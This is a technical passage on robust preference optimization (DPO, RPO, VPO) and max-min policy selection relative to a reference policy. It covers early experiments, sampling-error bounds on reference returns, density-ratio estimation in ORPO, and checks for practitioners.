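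Other researchers had already added a term to DPO that trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, because it worked better. The derivation gives a reason for this: adding the term optimizes the model for the worst reward function that fits the data, when rewards are measured relative to those of the preferred answers.

Liu, Lu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three answers, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain only one comparison, in which a beats b. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of b's probability to a's, so any policy that never gives b is optimal, including one that gives a half the time and the worthless c half the time. RPO's extra term raises the probability of a to 1.

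But this works because the baseline never gives c. Suppose the model can set each answer's probability separately, and c appears in no comparison. If we set the derivatives of the loss to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to 1, the trained probability of c exactly equals its probability under the baseline. With the preferred answers as the baseline, that probability is 0. If the baseline is the initial model and it gives c 10% of the time, the trained model will too. The max-min policy did the same with the mixed reference. Real language models can't adjust every probability separately, and what they learn from one prompt affects their answers to others, so in practice c's trained probability will match its baseline probability less closely.

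### Early experiments

Both papers tested their methods on small models from 2022 to 2024, so the results are mostly of historical interest. Cen and colleagues used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For each training question, they created three comparisons, each between the correct answer and a wrong one. They trained Flan-T5-XL and two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and evaluated them on 1,172 test questions. On all three models, VPO was more accurate than DPO and IPO, another direct method. DPO's accuracy fell significantly after 1,000 training steps, while VPO's stayed steady.

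This suggests that the extra term protects against overfitting, but is a weaker test of what happens with unfamiliar answers, because the comparisons included both the wrong options and the right one.

Liu, Lu and colleagues trained two models with about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and the other on Gemma. They used the same settings for DPO and RPO, except that RPO included the new term, with η = 0.005. GPT-4 judged the answers.

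| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head win rate (%) | 44.0 | 56.0 | 46.0 | 54.0 |
| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length (%) | 21.15 | 23.28 | 15.36 | 15.51 |

RPO did better on every measure, but the differences are small. The head-to-head results come from 150 prompts per model, so sampling error alone could be about 4 percentage points. The effect on training was clearer. Training was meant to make answers like the preferred ones more likely, but the probability of the preferred answers kept falling under DPO, while it stayed notably higher under RPO.

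### Later work

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made FREEHAND's objective practical for control tasks, using the policy that produced the data as the reference. They treat the problem as a game. In each round, one player looks for a reward function under which the current policy does badly compared with the data, and the other then improves the policy. To keep the reward functions plausible, the method penalizes them for disagreeing with the most likely one about the differences in reward between recorded trajectories.

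Kang and Oh prove a bound on how much data the method needs, without constructing a confidence set. In continuous control tasks, the method performed about as well as the best existing ones.

The 2026 textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, by Chen, Chi and colleagues, gives a cleaner version of VPO. It replaces the restriction on reward functions with a calibrated value function, which is the policy's average reward minus the calibration policy's, minus the KL penalty. Adding any c(x) to the reward leaves this value unchanged for every policy, as long as both averages use the same prompts.

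The textbook also covers online training, where the model keeps generating answers for people to compare. In this setting, VPO reverses the sign of the new term to favor reward functions that predict higher returns, which pushes the model away from the calibration policy and toward answers it hasn't tried. Chen and colleagues warn that a fixed calibration policy "determines which reward differences are emphasized" and can hinder this exploration. The bound on online VPO's total regret contains the factor exp(2R + R/β), where R limits the size of the rewards. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 160,000.

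Li and Yan (2025) refine the approach by using the current model as the calibration policy and updating it every round. They also draw one of the two answers from the current model and the other from the previous round's model. For a simple problem with a fixed set of options, the resulting bound avoids the exponential factor, although regret grows somewhat faster with the number of rounds. A reference that changes every round suits exploration, where the aim is to keep improving on the latest model. In offline training, it would lose the guarantee relative to a fixed policy that there was reason to trust.

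### Whether the calibration policy matters in practice

The theory implies that the choice of calibration policy can determine how a model treats answers that nobody has compared. The main experiments don't isolate this effect. In simulated problems with 10 or 50 possible answers, Cen and colleagues used the same policy to generate the data, anchor the KL penalty and calibrate the rewards. They leave closer analysis of this choice to future work. Liu, Lu and colleagues always used the preferred answers as the baseline, so their comparison with DPO shows the effect of adding the term but not of choosing that baseline. Li and Yan changed both the calibration policy and how answers were sampled.

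Cen and colleagues point out that several methods published at about the same time, including RPO, amount to VPO with different calibration policies. Comparing their published scores wouldn't isolate the effect of the calibration policy, because the methods also differ in other ways. A direct test would train two models with the same comparisons, initial model and strength of the term, taking the calibration answers from the preferred answers for one and from the initial model for the other. It would then measure how often each trained model gives answers unlike any in the comparisons, because the one-prompt calculation predicts the largest difference there.

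## Estimating the reference return

The guarantee that a max-min agent does at least as well as its reference policy assumes that the agent knows the reference's return under every hypothesis. In practice, the agent usually has only some recorded trajectories and may have thousands of hypotheses.

With linear rewards, the calculation takes little computation. The agent estimates the reference's feature counts by averaging the discounted feature totals from its trajectories, and the estimated return under weights w is the dot product of w and this average. In the grid experiment from *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, one vector and 2,000 dot products give the estimated returns for all 2,000 hypotheses.

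If rewards aren't linear, the agent has to store the trajectories and score each one under every hypothesis. With 100 trajectories of 200 steps each and 2,000 hypotheses, this takes 40 million reward evaluations but no new demonstrations. The agent can do this once and keep the results, because the reference policy's returns don't change as the agent learns. In the training rule that Javed and colleagues derive, these returns only help determine which hypotheses are among the worst few percent at each update.

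The recordings also have to be long enough. With a discount factor of 0.95, a feature that equals 1 at every step has a total of 20, but the first 20 steps contribute only 12.8. If the demonstrations stop there and the agent's return includes later steps, the comparison can be off by 7.2. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*, list the need for complete trajectories as a limitation of feature counts.

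### The error from a small sample

Suppose there are 10 features between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.95, and the agent has 100 independent, complete demonstrations. Each feature's discounted total then lies between 0 and 20. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of m independent samples can be from its true value when the samples lie in a range of width R. If we apply it to all k features at once, then with probability at least 1 − δ, no feature count is off by more than

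ε = R √( ln(2k/δ) / 2m )

At 95% confidence, this gives 20 × √(ln 400 / 200), or about 3.5. *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (2019) proves a bound of the same form for the largest error in an expert's average features.

To turn this into an error in the return, we need a limit on the weights. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Brown and Niekum require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1, which fixes each hypothesis's unit. The error in the return is then largest when all the weight is on the feature with the largest error, so the reference policy's estimated return is also off by at most 3.5, on a scale of 20.

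If the weight vector instead has length 1, the error in the return can be as large as the length of the error vector. For the same accuracy, the bound in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) then requires k times as many demonstrations, which would be 1,000 here.

The number of hypotheses doesn't appear in the formula for linear rewards, because the agent only estimates 10 numbers. If it scores trajectories under 2,000 nonlinear hypotheses, it estimates 2,000 numbers, and the same calculation gives an error of up to about 4.8. This calculation assumes that each hypothesis's rewards span a range of 1 and that the hypotheses don't depend on the demonstrations. If the inference method favors hypotheses under which the recorded trajectories score well, the agent will tend to overestimate the demonstrator's return under them. The agent can avoid this by inferring the hypotheses from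 half of the demonstrations and estimating the returns from the other half.

These bounds shrink slowly. Reducing the error from 3.5 to 0.35 takes 10,000 demonstrations. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calculates that a Hoeffding-based bound would need more than 1.6 million demonstrations to guarantee a normalized policy loss of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence.

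But Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, in which demonstrations vary as much as possible, and real ones usually vary less. If each feature's total has a standard deviation of 2 across the 100 demonstrations, a normal approximation gives an error of about 0.6 instead of 3.5. The grid experiment used a single demonstration, for which the formula gives an error larger than the whole scale. Moves in that grid were deterministic, so the counts would be exact if the demonstrator always took the same route, but we can't tell from one demonstration whether it did.

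Brown and Niekum avoid estimating the demonstrator's return by bounding the policy's regret under the sampled hypotheses instead. They use the demonstrations only to infer the hypotheses, so partial recordings are enough, and their method needs several orders of magnitude fewer demonstrations than earlier high-confidence bounds. However, the agent has to solve a planning problem for every hypothesis. The bound also depends on the model of how the demonstrator chooses actions, unlike a bound from Hoeffding's inequality.

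### From "never worse" to "at most 2ε worse"

Suppose the estimated reference return Ĵ(π_ref; r) is within ε of the true one under every hypothesis, and the agent knows its own returns exactly. It picks the policy π̂ with the largest lowest estimated gain. The reference's estimated gain over itself is J(π_ref; r) − Ĵ(π_ref; r), which is at least −ε. If the agent can copy the reference, π̂'s lowest estimated gain is therefore at least −ε too. Under the true reward r*,

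J(π̂; r*) − J(π_ref; r*) = [J(π̂; r*) − Ĵ(π_ref; r*)] + [Ĵ(π_ref; r*) − J(π_ref; r*)] ≥ −ε − ε

So the agent may do worse than the reference, but by no more than 2ε. In the worked example, 2ε is about 6.9 on a scale of 20, which is a weak guarantee.

The loss can be nearly 2ε. For example, if ε is 1, the agent might overestimate the reference policy's return by 1 under hypothesis A and underestimate it by 1 under hypothesis B.

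| Policy | True gain, A | True gain, B | Estimated gain, A | Estimated gain, B | Lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Alternative | 0.1 | −1.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

The agent chooses the alternative, which is 0.1 better than the reference if A is true but 1.9 worse if B is true. It does so because overestimating the reference's return under A lowers every policy's estimated gain under A, which makes A look like the main danger.

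Taking the minimum of noisy estimates tends to give a result that is too low. Even if the errors in the reference returns average zero, the lowest estimated gain tends to come from a hypothesis under which the agent overestimated the reference return. With linear rewards, these hypotheses put large positive weights on features that happened to be unusually common in the demonstrations. Adding hypotheses increases the chance that at least one has a large error. Averaging over the worst few percent of hypotheses reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

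The agent can restore the original guarantee if it can run the reference policy itself. If π̂'s lowest estimated gain is v, its true gain is at least v − ε. The agent should switch to π̂ only if v is greater than ε, and otherwise keep the reference. With the numbers above, it would need an estimated gain of more than 3.5.

### Using counts from another environment

More demonstrations don't help if they come from the wrong environment. The training feature counts that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used as an offset may be unattainable in a new environment, in which case the worst-case gain is no longer guaranteed to be nonnegative.

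Suppose a robot's route in training crossed six cells of dirt. In the new environment, it can either cross 12 cells of dirt to avoid lava, or cross six cells of dirt and one of lava. Under hypothesis A, the reward is −5 per cell of dirt and −6 per cell of lava. Under hypothesis B, it is −1 for dirt and −12 for lava. The table shows each route's lowest gain with three references.

| Reference | Going around | Crossing | Choice |
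|---|---|---|---|
| Training counts | −30 | −12 | Crossing |
| A person who goes around in the new environment | 0 | −6 | Going around |
| The proxy's best route in the new environment | −24 | 0 | Crossing |

With the training counts, both routes have a negative gain under both hypotheses. The six extra cells of dirt lower the gain by 30 under A but only 6 under B, so A determines the longer route's worst-case gain and the robot crosses the lava. The difference in length between the two environments acts like an arbitrary constant that varies between hypotheses, which the subtraction was supposed to remove.

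We could instead subtract the training route's average reward at every step, so that each step on dirt scores 0 under both hypotheses. The robot would then go around, because its lowest score would be 0, compared with −11 for crossing. But a hundred-step route over dirt would also score 0, so the robot would have no reason to arrive quickly.

Running the reference again in the new environment makes its counts achievable, but the result depends on how we do it. If we plan again with the proxy, which has no penalty for lava, the reference goes straight through the lava and the robot does the same. A policy that imitates a person may behave erratically in places unlike its training data. Asking the person for new demonstrations avoids these problems but takes the most effort. A good simulator helps reduce the sampling error, since 10,000 simulated runs are much easier to collect than 10,000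 demonstrations.

Shaping terms can also fail to cancel if the new runs start from different states than the training runs. Suppose one hypothesis includes a shaping bonus whose potential is minus the distance to the target. This adds the starting distance to every policy's return. If the training runs began 10 cells from the target and the new runs begin 30 cells away, every policy's gain under that hypothesis rises by 20. The hypothesis may then stop being binding, although its ranking of policies hasn't changed.

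### States the reference never visits

Some methods need more than the reference policy's return. To find the worst case over all rewards that correlate with a proxy, Liu and colleagues need the density ratio between the agent's visits and the reference's. In a small grid, they estimate this ratio by counting visits. For a chatbot, they compute it from the probabilities that the two language models assign to each answer. In larger environments, they train a classifier to tell the two policies apart.

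The classifier is a neural network that outputs a number d(s, a) for each pair. Training minimizes

average over the reference's pairs of log(1 + e^d) + average over the agent's pairs of log(1 + e^(−d))

If the agent visits a pair with frequency p and the reference visits it with frequency q, the classifier's best output d satisfies e^d = p/q, the density ratio. If the classifier has learned nothing and outputs 0 everywhere, every estimated ratio is 1. The agent then appears to behave exactly like the reference, so the penalty for leaving it disappears.

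This seems to be close to what happened in Laidlaw and colleagues' original implementation of ORPO. Liu and colleagues found that its classifier got only a few updates in each round of training. In the traffic task, its loss stayed at about 1.4, about the same as the loss of a classifier that outputs 0 everywhere (2 ln 2, or 1.39). Two identical policies would also produce this loss, but the ORPO policy sometimes visited pairs that the reference didn't. When Liu and colleagues trained their own classifier for 200 passes over the data in each round, its loss fell below 0.2.

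The table shows the share of time each policy spent in pairs that the reference never visited, as far as the researchers could detect. ORPO* is ORPO with the longer classifier training.

| Environment | ORPO | ORPO* | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.038% | 0.018% | 0 |
| Tomatoes | 0.025% | 0.003% | 0.001% |

In both tasks, better estimates of the ratio reduced these visits, but ORPO* had a lower true return than ORPO. The low figure for max-min training in the tomato task also depends on the assumed correlation. With a correlation of 0.7 instead of 0.4, the max-min policy spent about 1% of its time in unseen pairs.

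Liu and colleagues identified unseen pairs in continuous environments by checking whether the classifier's output became infinite, so the zero for traffic means only that it never did. They found no unseen pairs for any policy in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but longer training barely improved the classifier there, and they suspect it may have missed rare events. A finite sample can't distinguish pairs the reference never visits from pairs it rarely visits. If the reference visits a pair once in 100,000 steps, a batch of 40,000 steps will miss it about two times in three.

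Liu and colleagues also prove that the average error in the ratio shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes about 16 times as much data. This average weights each pair by how often the reference visits it, so the bound constrains the error least for rarely visited pairs, where the ratio can be largest and matters most for the worst case.

For pairs that the reference never visits, the designer has to supply a lowest possible reward. If this floor is −1,000 standard deviations, the ORPO policy loses another 0.25 in the tomato task because of the unseen pairs, and the max-min policy loses another 0.01.

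### Checks to run before trusting the choice

A practitioner can start by listing the binding hypotheses for the chosen policy and its closest rivals. The weights in these hypotheses may show that the proxy omits something, such as political cost in the pandemic task. When Liu and colleagues evaluated the ORPO policy with the true reward's features, the binding hypothesis gave this cost a weight of 0.95, the largest of the four. The practitioner can spot a missing feature this way only if the hypotheses include it. If a binding hypothesis seems absurd, the practitioner can reconsider whether it belongs in the set.

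The next step is to swap the reference for another reasonable one, such as a second demonstrator, and solve the problem again. The delivery robot fails this test because it chose whichever of its three routes was the reference. Resampling the demonstrations with replacement is a milder test of whether sampling error alone could change the choice.

The designer can test whether the choice depends on arbitrary units by multiplying one hypothesis by 2 or 10. With the road as the reference and only the three original routes, the delivery robot passes this test, because both other routes do worse than the road under some hypothesis at any scale. It fails with the fast road and the bridge, and the designer then needs a reason for the units or a method that sets them.

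Adding a constant to the reward at every step under one hypothesis tests the code. If episodes can't end early, this shouldn't change the choice. If it does, the agent's return and the reference's probably cover different numbers of steps or use different discounting. For example, if demonstrations stop after 20 steps and only the reference's return is discounted, adding 1 to every reward could raise the agent's return by 20 and the reference's by 12.8.
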